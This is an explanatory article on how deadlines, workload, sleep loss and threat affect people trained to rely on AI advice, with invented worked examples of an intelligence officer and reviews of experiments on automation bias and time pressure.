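# Time pressure, fatigue and combat stress as threats to trained reliance on AI advice

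## What does it mean to train someone to rely on AI advice?

Armed forces use many decision aids, systems that recommend a decision but leave a person to make it. These range from simple alarms that sound when a gauge passes a fixed value to language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. None of these systems is always right, so reliance training teaches people when to accept a recommendation and when to look at the evidence first. Trainees usually learn this in calm conditions, with time to think, whereas operations bring deadlines, competing tasks, lost sleep and danger.

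The example used throughout is an intelligence officer at a brigade headquarters who has to judge whether a column of trucks is carrying rockets or food. She has five source reports: two sets of drone images, an intercepted radio message, a patrol's sighting and an informant's account. A language model has processed all five, and its recommendation is "rockets", with a short summary of the reasons. The officer can accept the recommendation without checking, reject it, or compare the summary with the source reports.

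### Trust, reliance and error

Reliance is what the officer does with the advice, while trust is what she feels or believes about the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as observable behaviour and trust as the attitude that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction between trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which concerns whether people act on that party's advice.

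Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. The officer may think poorly of the model and accept its answer anyway, because nobody else has had time to read the reports. She may think well of it and still reject its answer on the trucks, because she knows that road and the model has no information about it. A trust questionnaire at the end of a course is therefore weak evidence that the course worked. The course should be judged by how trainees treat the next wrong recommendation.

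Reliance is calibrated when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a model says that trucks carrying food are carrying rockets and an officer reports rockets up the chain of command. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, which can also get people killed if an officer dismisses accurate warnings of rockets. A commander who has heard only warnings about AI may worry only about overreliance.

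Unlike these terms, which describe results, automation bias describes a way of working in which a person uses the system's output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it herself. An officer who forwards the summary without opening any of the reports shows automation bias even when the summary is correct. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier studied the habit in simulated flying tasks. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of error it can produce. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the system without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to report it. If the model's overnight summary leaves out a new mortar position and the officer doesn't notice it in the patrol report, she has made an omission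 error.

Commission errors can happen in two ways, and Skitka designed some of her studies to tell them apart. The officer may never open the source reports, or she may open them, see that the drone images show grain sacks, and still give the model's answer more weight than the images. Extra time might help an officer who skipped the reports, but it would help much less if she had read and discounted them.

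### Two measures of reliance

The number of times people accept wrong advice is a flawed measure of overreliance, because it includes cases where they had already made the same mistake themselves. Suppose the officer looks at the trucks before she sees any advice and wrongly concludes "rockets", and the model's answer is also "rockets". Her final report is wrong, but the advice did not change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a judgment first, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. They exclude every case in which the first judgment and the advice agree, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the system or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases.

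- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) use the same pair.

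The invented figures below show how the ratios work. In an exercise, the officer judges 100 truck columns on a calm day and 100 equally hard ones on a day when her commander hurries her. The quality of her first judgments and of the model's advice is the same on both days, and only how she treats the advice changes.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Calm day | Rushed day |
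|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | agreement, not counted | 52 | 52 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | agreement, not counted | 8 | 8 |
| wrong | right | right | she rightly switches | 15 | 20 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 10 | 5 |
| right | wrong | right | she rightly holds firm | 12 | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | 3 | 9 |

On the calm day, her first judgment was wrong and the advice was right in 25 cases. She switched in 15 of them, so RAIR is 15/25, or 0.60. In another 15 cases, her first judgment was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her judgment in 12 of them, so RSR is 12/15, or 0.80. On the rushed day, RAIR rises to 20/25, or 0.80, and RSR falls to 6/15, or 0.40.

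Hurry has tripled the number of times the model led her from a right answer to a wrong one. Her final accuracy hardly moves, from 79 right answers to 78, so accuracy alone would not reveal the harm. She has become more willing to accept all advice, good and bad, and the gains from the good advice nearly cancel the losses from the bad. A rise in RAIR with a fall in RSR usually means this has happened. A rise in both would mean that she had become better at telling good advice from bad, and a fall in both that she had become worse.

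Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" when the person with the advice does better than either the person or the system alone. In this example the officer alone would score 67 and the model alone 77, so her reliance counts as appropriate on both days, including the one with nine cases of overreliance. Where a false report of rockets can lead to an air strike, that test is too easy to pass, and the two ratios are worth reading separately.

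The ratios also have limits. They don't measure checking, so an officer who switches after reading all five reports scores the same as one who switches on a hunch. They leave out cases in which person and model are both wrong, which matter because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. They also exclude omission errors, because in those cases there is no recommendation to accept or reject. Finally, they require a first judgment, which a busy officer may never form before the recommendation appears on her screen. Making people commit to a judgment first may well make them more careful than they would otherwise be.

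The field has not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 10 reported RAIR, 9 reported RSR and 13 reported a plain overreliance rate. Measured by overreliance rate, which includes the cases of shared error, the officer accepts 11 of 23 wrong recommendations on the calm day and 17 of 23 on the rushed one. This measure also shows worse reliance on the rushed day, but its figures can't be compared with an RSR from another study. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, so even a well-measured result may not carry over to a trained officer.

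### What reliance training contains

A course in reliance has up to three parts. The simplest teaches what information the system draws on, how often it is wrong, and in what kinds of cases. The officer might learn that the system tends to count two reports as independent confirmation when both trace back to one informant. Such facts are useful only where errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can learn to spot systematic errors but not random ones, and that if nobody can detect the errors, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the machine. But the officer has the source reports, and reading them can expose even an error that fits no pattern, if she has the time and attention to do it.

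The next part is practice with errors, in which instructors mix wrong recommendations with right ones, let the trainee accept or reject them, and then tell her the correct answers. How well the effect lasts has to be tested by experiment. The last part is a checking routine, a fixed sequence she follows whether or not she has doubts: she writes down a judgment before looking at the advice, opens at least two source reports, and looks for the fact that would prove the model wrong. Skitka tried both training and an on-screen prompt to verify as possible remedies for automation bias. A checking routine takes time on every case, including the many in which the advice was right, so it is the easiest part to drop under pressure.

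American forces now use AI advice on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir developed, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine command. It has more than 100,000 users across the Pentagon, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The separate GenAI.mil platform offers commercial language models and had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. One industry adviser, quoted in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding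 GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, sees its agents handling paperwork, not combat decisions. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) orders all Marines to finish a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December. Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, describes a separate Marine rule that requires users to verify output independently before they put it into official products. Congress has also added a requirement, but AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) shows that it concerns the cybersecurity of AI, not reliance on its advice.

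Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of about one every three minutes. Many teams can work at once, so the figure does not show how long any one officer had, but it gives an idea of the pace at which a checking routine would have to work. The Marine course has a more modest aim. The order puts awareness ahead of technical expertise, and its stated goal is for Marines to want to keep experimenting with AI tools "to increase their operational tempo". It mentions practical exercises with a language model but no drill in catching wrong answers. The Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, told the MeriTalk event that training was the key to adoption and that some Marines were "very hesitant", which is a concern about under-reliance. The rule on verification addresses overreliance but does not give Marines practice in verifying. Further training material on Maven is on a secure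 website, so outsiders cannot judge what it teaches about the system's mistakes.

### Four pressures

Four kinds of conditions might undo such training, and each would affect the officer differently. A deadline gives her less time than she would otherwise take. She may be rested, calm and free of other work, but reading the five reports takes ten minutes and the commander wants an answer in three. Under a heavy workload, the answer may not be due until noon, but she is also following radio traffic and has a dozen other requests open, so every check takes attention away from something else. Sleep loss impairs the officer herself, so after a night and a day awake she could misread the patrol report even with one task and no time limit. Threat, such as shelling near the headquarters, can set off acute stress, a short-lived response of body and mind that researchers can track through signs such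 as the hormone cortisol.

Time pressure, workload, fatigue and fear tend to occur together in operations, so experimenters have good reason to study them separately. Theories of stress predict different effects for each, and the remedies differ too. A shorter checklist might help with a deadline and a second analyst with workload, but neither makes up for lost sleep. If a study keeps soldiers awake, hurries them and frightens them, and they then accept more wrong advice, a commander cannot tell from the results which remedy to choose. Separating these factors is hard even in a laboratory, because an added task also cuts the time left for the original one, and a countdown clock can itself be frightening.

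A pressure can also act at different points in the decision. It may worsen the officer's first judgment, stop her opening the reports, or change how much weight she gives the model's answer after she reads them. RAIR and RSR do not separate these effects, and a change in first judgments can make the ratios misleading. Suppose that, in the calm-day example, tiredness cuts the cases in which her first judgment is right and the model is wrong from 15 to 8, because in the other seven she now makes the same mistake as the model. If she keeps her answer in seven of the remaining eight, which are probably the easy ones, her RSR rises from 0.80 to 0.88, although she now ends up wrong in eight of the original 15 cases instead of three.

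## Why would stress change how people treat advice?

Psychologists have proposed several ways pressure could change how the officer treats the model's answer, and some of them would make her check more. A useful theory has to specify which part of the decision changes. For decades textbooks taught a simpler inverted U, in which performance rises with arousal, peaks at a middling level and then falls. The curve includes no mechanism, so it can't be used to predict whether a frightened officer will open the patrol report. It goes back to 1908 experiments in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks of different strengths but didn't measure how aroused the mice were. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent also found that different stresses affected the same task differently. Lost sleep slowed people down without making them less accurate, while noise made them less accurate without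 slowing them.

### Narrowed attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people under stress take in fewer cues and drop the least central ones first. The officer's screen might show "rockets" in large type and hide each source report behind a link. If her attention narrows to the recommendation, she accepts it without noticing that she has skipped the reports. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes a similar narrowing in cockpits, where a crew under high stress fixes on one stimulus, such as a warning signal, and neglects other information.

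Attention narrows onto whatever stands out most, though, which may not be the machine. If a patrol leader shouts over the radio that he can see rocket tubes, she may overlook a correct recommendation of "food". This account therefore predicts that she will check less in general, but will accept more advice only when it is the most prominent thing in front of her. It also predicts more omission errors, because if the summary leaves out a mortar position, she will no longer look at the report that mentions it.

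### From deliberate to intuitive judgment

Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, argues that under stress people may use fast, effortless rules of thumb instead of deliberating slowly. The biological part of the argument concerns the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that keeps goals in mind and directs attention towards them. According to Datta and Arnsten (2019), in *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, uncontrollable stress releases high levels of noradrenaline and dopamine. These set off chemical signals that open potassium channels, weakening the connections between cells in this region and making the cells fire less. This description fits an officer under shelling she cannot stop better than one with a long list of requests.

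The clearest evidence for the shift is a drug experiment. In *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2016) gave 83 men either cortisol or a drug that raises noradrenaline activity, or both, or a placebo. After 45 minutes the men answered three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 euros together, and the bat costs a euro more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Men who had taken cortisol gave fewer correct answers and more of the tempting wrong ones. Their other mistakes were no more common, which suggests that cortisol had not simply made them worse at arithmetic. The noradrenaline drug made no difference.

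The effect was modest, and the experiment included no women. Margittai and colleagues also caution that a pill can raise cortisol above natural levels and does not reproduce the feeling of being threatened.

Even if the shift towards intuition is real, intuition does not always lead people to accept the machine's advice. When the recommendation appears first, "rockets" comes to mind and the officer has to deliberate to reject it. When she has already judged that the trucks are carrying food, her own answer comes easily. *Stress potentiates decision biases* lists a reduced readiness to adjust initial judgments among the effects of stress, so she would tend to keep "food" whether or not the model was right. In an experiment that asks for a first judgment, that would lower RAIR and raise RSR. The theory therefore predicts over-reliance in a study that shows the advice at once and under-reliance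 in a study that shows it after a first judgment.

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, derive another prediction from the prefrontal account. People need attention and memory to notice that an aid is performing worse than they expected. If stress reduces them, people may go on relying on an aid that has become unreliable. McGuire and Bernkopf also separate stress from time pressure, because a short deadline could force even a calm person to give a quick, intuitive answer.

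Several findings count against a general shift to intuition under stress. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, threatened participants with unpredictable electric shocks. They tested for the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss, and for a preference for smaller rewards that come sooner. The threat stressed the participants, and both biases appeared, but neither grew stronger. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to Acute Stress Enhances Decision-Making Competence*, found that people made better decisions after a stressful social task. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* presents brain scans as support for Yu's model, although the stressed participants in that study chose the safe option more often. If both greater caution and greater recklessness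 count as signs of intuition, the model gives little guidance about whether an officer will check the AI's advice.

### Reversion to habit

In this research, a habit is a response that a person keeps giving to a cue even after she stops wanting the result. The idea that stress favours habits became established through two experiments by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, published in 2009 and 2010. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues repeated both with larger samples in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (2023). Participants learned which symbols to click for chocolate milk or orange juice, ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and then chose between the symbols again. Half of them held a hand in ice water, in one study before the learning and in the other after the meal. Someone acting on her goals should click less often for the flavour she has just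 filled up on, but neither the stressed nor the unstressed participants did so. Since the unstressed participants showed no goal-directed choice, the replications could not test whether stress takes it away.

Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, put about half of 129 people through a stress procedure, such as a mock job interview in front of a jury, and then trained everyone over 784 trials to press a particular key for each picture. When participants later had to press the other key, stress made no difference to how strongly the trained key interfered. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. But the participants were stressed before they learned the habit, whereas soldiers usually learn in calm conditions and face stress afterwards.

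The habit account still has some support. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* decoded brain activity and found weaker traces of the outcome and stronger traces of the response in stressed people. Other studies, reviewed by Smeets and colleagues and by Zwosta and colleagues, found a shift toward habit only in people with a strong cortisol reaction or low working memory capacity. This evidence doesn't show that stress makes everyone fall back on habit.

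The effect of stress on reliance training depends on which habit the officer falls back on. If she has drilled the checking routine until she opens two source reports without thinking, stress would help to preserve it. Firefighters' guidance lets them depart from standard procedures when conditions are unprecedented and lives are at risk, yet *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* argues that the stress of those moments may push them towards the procedures. But the Flight Safety Foundation describes pilots under high stress who forget learned procedures and revert to techniques from aircraft they flew before. An officer who drilled checking for a week and then accepted several hundred correct recommendations at her desk has probably made a habit of accepting them.

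### Effort and priorities

People under stress may check advice less because they have judged that checking isn't worth the effort. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes theories in which people constantly weigh the energy a task takes against the value of its result. On this view, a tired or hurried officer can still check but chooses an easier strategy. She would check less when the system has a good record and little depends on the answer, and start checking again if a commander told her that an air strike would follow. The warning would probably help less if stress had weakened the prefrontal control she needs for checking.

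The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model also treats effort as a limited resource. As *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* summarises it, people perform well-learned tasks almost automatically in easy conditions. When demands exceed what automatic control can handle, they put in extra effort to protect the main task. Lesser tasks suffer, and people turn to rules of thumb to get through them. If the strain is intense or lasts too long, the effort runs out and the main task suffers too. *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, a later theory built on Hockey's, emphasises that the extra effort also makes people less comfortable and worsens their mood. They can avoid these effects by lowering their goals.

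The model can predict less checking or more, depending on what the officer regards as her main task. If, after a night awake, she thinks her job is to get an answer out on time, checking becomes a lesser task and she forwards the summary unread. If she thinks her job is to get the trucks right, she knows she is tired, so she opens all five reports, reads the patrol's account twice and lets the radio log fall behind. In one experiment, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours similarly checked an automated diagnosis more thoroughly than people who had slept.

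This flexibility is useful, but it also lets an experimenter make Hockey's model fit any result by deciding afterward which task was the main one. A fair test has to set the task priorities in advance and measure the other tasks too, because people might keep up their accuracy on the trucks by neglecting the radio.

### When is a check worth making?

A bad check can be worse than none, so skipping a check is not always a failure. As a simple model, suppose the aid is right with probability *r*, and a check rejects a wrong recommendation with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. The question has two possible answers, rockets or food, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer.

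An officer who accepts all advice is right with probability *r*. If she checks all of it, she is right with probability *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*d*. Checking therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *r*)*d*, the share of cases in which it corrects an error, exceeds *rf*, the share in which it introduces one.

If an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, a careful check might catch eight of the ten wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.8) and reject about two of the 90 right ones (*f* = 0.02). Accuracy would then rise from 90% to 96.2%. A rushed check that catches only three of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.3) and rejects nine of the right ones (*f* = 0.10) would lower accuracy to 84%. An officer who can manage only the rushed check would do better to accept every recommendation.

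The table repeats the calculation for a less reliable aid, and for the 90% reliable aid when acting on incorrect advice is five times as bad as rejecting correct advice. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Measure | Accept everything | Careful check | Rushed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9, errors cost the same | accuracy | 90% | 96.2% | 84% |
| *r* = 0.6, errors cost the same | accuracy | 60% | 90.8% | 66% |
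| *r* = 0.9, acting on wrong advice costs five times as much | cost per 100 cases | 50 | 11.8 | 44 |

When reliability falls to 0.6, perhaps because the enemy has started jamming the drones, the rushed check beats plain acceptance by six points. Checking beats acceptance when *r* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is 0.75 for the rushed check and about 0.98 for the careful one. The officer therefore needs to know roughly how reliable the system is now, which is why McGuire and Bernkopf's worry about feedback matters. Accepting everything may stop being a good policy within days, and a stressed officer may miss the change.

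Even if the aid stays 90% accurate, a rushed check can be better than accepting everything when acting on wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If the harms are five units and one unit, accepting 100 recommendations means acting on ten wrong ones, for a total of 50 units. With the rushed check she acts on seven wrong ones and rejects nine right ones, for a total of 44. The rushed check is worth making when acting on wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

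Whether it is worse to accept wrong advice or to reject correct advice depends on what the advice is. Suppose a false report of rockets, which might lead to an air strike on food trucks, is five times as bad as missing real rockets. Even a hasty check is then worthwhile when the aid recommends "rockets". When it recommends "food", wrongly rejecting the advice produces the false report, so checking is riskier. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and the aid is equally reliable for both answers, accepting "food" does 10 units of harm per 100 cases, compared with 11 for a careful check and 52 for a rushed one. A sensible officer would therefore check "rockets" and accept "food", though an observer who counted only skipped checks might call her inconsistent.

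The model leaves out time, which she often lacks. Suppose she has an hour for 20 recommendations, or three minutes each, and a careful check takes ten minutes. She gets 84% right if she rushes all 20, but about 92% if she checks six carefully and accepts the other 14. She can improve on that by checking the six that look most doubtful. The model also assumes that a check works equally well in every case, but the reports that mislead the system may mislead her too, and then *d* will be lowest for the errors she most needs to catch.

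### More acceptance or worse judgment

Pressure can make people accept more advice without making them worse at telling good advice from bad, or it can reduce that ability. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these effects. In this theory, an officer who checks a recommendation gathers some amount of evidence against it and rejects it if the evidence passes a threshold. Under pressure, she may raise the threshold and accept more recommendations, both good and bad. Or the evidence may become less clear because she has read one report instead of five or misread the one she opened.

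The figures below are again for an aid that is right 90% of the time. In the second row, the officer demands stronger evidence before she rejects advice, but her ability to tell good advice from bad, measured with the usual bell-curve version of the theory, is the same as in the first.

| How she checks | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
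| Careful check | 98% | 20% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Careful check, higher threshold | 99.5% | 37% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| Rushed check | 90% | 70% | 88% | 84% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Raising the threshold nearly doubles the wrong advice she accepts but lowers her accuracy by less than half a point. The rushed check lowers her accuracy by 12 points, although she accepts slightly less advice overall than she did with the careful check. An experimenter who recorded only how often people followed the aid would therefore see more reliance where accuracy barely changed and less where it fell sharply. McGuire and Bernkopf report a possible case of lost discrimination, in which stressed men who did not know they were earning money for correct answers distinguished less sharply between a reliable and an unreliable AI partner.

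Both changes can happen together, as in the invented example of the officer's rushed day. She switched to the model's answer more often than on the calm day, and the gap between her switching rates for right and wrong advice shrank from 40 points to 20.

Accepting more advice under pressure is sometimes the right response, so a rise in acceptance does not by itself show that training has failed. The test is how much more often people accept right advice than wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything fails this test, but she may have realised that her hurried checks were doing harm. To find out whether such checks do harm, experimenters would have to make some participants under the same pressure check every case, then measure how many wrong recommendations they catch and how many right ones they reject.

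## Do short deadlines make operators follow automated aids more often?

Short deadlines usually make operators follow automated aids more often, which can help as well as harm. Researchers test this by giving people a simple aid, such as a program that flags weapons in X-ray images, and cutting the time they have to decide. The tasks are narrower than the officer's. Most call for a choice between two answers within seconds, and many of the participants were students, novices or online volunteers. The advantage of these studies is that the experimenter knows exactly which recommendations were wrong.

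### Deadlines as a cure for under-reliance

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This extra dependence improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

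Rice and colleagues saw this as a possible cure for under-reliance on good aids. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) recounts earlier work by the same group in which people with a highly reliable aid tended to ignore its advice when they had enough time, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they had little chance to overrule the aid, so they followed it, and their results equalled or exceeded the aid's.

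In the 2013 experiment, time pressure helped much less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense, because a person who can spot a target at a glance has less to gain from following the aid. Time pressure therefore works as a cure only when the aid is strong and people do the task badly. In the checking model, too, hurried checks do the most harm when the aid is good and the checker is poor.

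A commander who used short deadlines to make operators follow an aid would also need to know that the aid was still reliable that day. Nothing in the 2009 results suggests that people under time pressure became more selective about which aid to follow. Time pressure also makes people worse at finding targets themselves, though, which may explain part of their performance loss with the unreliable aid.

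### Calling for a machine-made plan

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a longer task at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants assigned Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to planned missions. Each missile had to carry the right warhead and navigation equipment. Participants were also to cover the high-priority missions first, choose missiles with a good chance of hitting, and favour ships due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best available, and the experimenters told participants this during training.

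Each participant planned two strikes. They had five minutes for one, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. The other began with the same five-minute limit, but after three and a half minutes a message from Central Command reversed the mission priorities, which left 90 seconds to replan. Software faults spoiled the data of two of the 18 participants. The remaining 16 were mostly MIT students.

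The odds of calling on the computer more often were twice as high in the hurried scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half the planners called on it at least once with ample time, doubled odds would mean that two-thirds did so when hurried. Plan quality did not differ detectably between the scenarios, and neither did the sequences of mouse actions from which Boussemart and colleagues inferred planning strategies. They suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to hurt performance, or that the computer's help made up for the damage.

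The new orders in the hurried scenario could also explain the result. They required people to make a second plan, and planners might have pressed the button again even with plenty of time. Boussemart and colleagues checked the first three and a half minutes and found no difference between the scenarios. That makes it unlikely that one scenario was simply harder, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new orders from that of the deadline. A cleaner test would have reversed the orders in both scenarios and left plenty of time in one.

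In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the computer after the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were imperfect. The experimenters had the impression that the change of orders hurt these people most. The best hurried plan came from a participant who trusted the algorithm, asked it for a plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

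One participant was an experienced US Air Force officer who had designed flight plans with a computer's help. He said that training and experience had taught him to trust the automation, and that its plan was "good enough". Boussemart and colleagues observed that users like him changed their strategy little under time pressure. This is only one case, but it is rare evidence of a trained habit under a deadline, and his habit was to accept the automation's plan. The experiment included no one whom an instructor had drilled in checking such plans.

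### Advice before or after inspection

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested whether the effect of a deadline depends on when the advice arrives. They ran two experiments with a simulated luggage-screening task, in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked without an aid, some with a highly reliable one and some with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection. In the second, participants inspected the image, then saw the advice, then made a final decision.

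The shorter deadline worsened performance with and without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only without an aid when the advice came afterward. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, so Rieger and Manzey did not find the benefit that Rice and colleagues had reported.

An aid's accuracy doesn't depend on how long the person has to look, so anyone who simply accepted its advice would have scored the same at 4.5 seconds as at 9. Because performance fell in the first experiment, participants must have kept judging the images themselves and sometimes rejected the advice on the basis of a poorer look. The second experiment probably differed because people had already formed a view, and some sense of how uncertain it was, when the advice arrived. They could then defer to the aid on the images they had seen least clearly.

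A face-matching experiment offers some support for this explanation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the photographs showed the same person and how sure they were. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the experimenters told participants so.

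Participants switched to the system's answer in about 30% of cases when they had only been guessing, and in about 7% when they had been "definitely" sure. These rates were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong, so people were relying on their own doubt, which was a poor guide to whether the system had made a mistake.

The shorter deadline reduced accuracy more on first answers than on final ones. The averages that Hua and colleagues report imply that first-answer accuracy fell from about 68% at ten seconds to about 63% at two seconds. After participants had seen the advice, accuracy was 79.8% at ten seconds and 77.6% at two. As in Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, advice given after a first judgment made up for much of the accuracy lost to time pressure.

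Participants also changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces only briefly, on 17.7% of pairs at two seconds compared with 14.8% at ten. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they also point out that hurried participants are wrong more often, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more occasions to switch. The published figures imply that participants switched in roughly half of their disagreements with the system at every deadline, so their willingness to accept advice may hardly have changed.

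The results for the system's errors are less reassuring. Among participants whose first answer was right when the system was wrong, about 31% abandoned their answer at ten seconds, 45% at five and 44% at two. Relative self-reliance fell from about 0.69 at ten seconds to about 0.56 at two. Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but the system made only two errors per person at each deadline. They say a larger set of errors is needed to settle the matter.

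If stress makes people cling to their first judgment, they should change their minds less often under pressure, but participants in this experiment did so more often. The experiment is not a strong test of that theory, though, because Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could take to answer. The short deadline therefore gave participants worse evidence without forcing them to decide quickly. An officer who has three minutes to read the reports and answer has to do both, working from worse evidence and deciding quickly.

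Rieger and Manzey's comparison of early and late advice also has a weakness. They tested each order in a separate experiment, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result. Still, the result favours the checking routine in which the officer writes down a judgment before she looks at the advice, though this would take up part of her three minutes.

### Searching less of the picture

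Three of the Berlin experiments hid the picture and made participants uncover it with the mouse. This directly recorded how much evidence they looked at, which final answers don't show.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or a knife in an X-ray image. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, apart from a small window that participants could move. In half of the trials, an aid gave advice first, with a red or green signal. The aid was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

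Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that people searching bags for weapons depended more on an automated aid when hurried. Participants given ten seconds were right in 90.4% of trials, compared with 83.7% for those given five. The shorter deadline hurt performance about as much with the aid as without it. Both the shorter deadline and the aid made people stop searching sooner when the bag held no weapon.

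They offer two reasons why their result differs from those of Rice's group. The earlier experiments used much shorter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In the luggage task, people were also right more often without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to rely on it. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only 45 participants and tested different people at each deadline.

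In the luggage task, hurried participants became more reluctant to report a weapon and missed more weapons. Some of the extra misses may have come from running out of time rather than from a change in judgment, because the experimenters had told participants that failing to answer in time would count as "no weapon". An officer's silence can similarly count as approval if a report goes up the chain of command unless she objects.

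*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) reports the other two experiments. Participants searched for target letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. The deadline varied between images in the first experiment and between blocks of images in the second. Time pressure made unaided participants worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but not those with the aid.

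Participants also searched less when they were in a hurry and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that they followed the advice without checking it thoroughly. This is some of the most direct evidence that deadlines reduce checking, because it is based on what people looked at. It does not show that checking less was a mistake, since the aid was better at the task than the participants were, and those who searched less under its guidance maintained their performance. An unreliable aid would have been a harder test of whether people can check less without performing worse.

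### Why people with an aid often do worse than the aid

Even with a highly reliable aid, participants in the medical search task detected targets less well than the aid alone, whether or not they were in a hurry. Most combinations of person and aid in the 2020 luggage experiments also did worse than the aid alone. At each deadline in the face-matching study, the average participant with the system's advice did worse than the system. Someone who can overrule an accurate aid will do at least as well as the aid only if the advice she rejects is wrong more often than it is right.

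Participants in Hua and colleagues' study scored 79%, but would have scored 92.3% by accepting every answer from the system. The study's totals roughly account for the difference. Participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice on about 15% of all pairs, which lowered their score, and kept a right answer despite wrong advice on only about 2%, which raised it.

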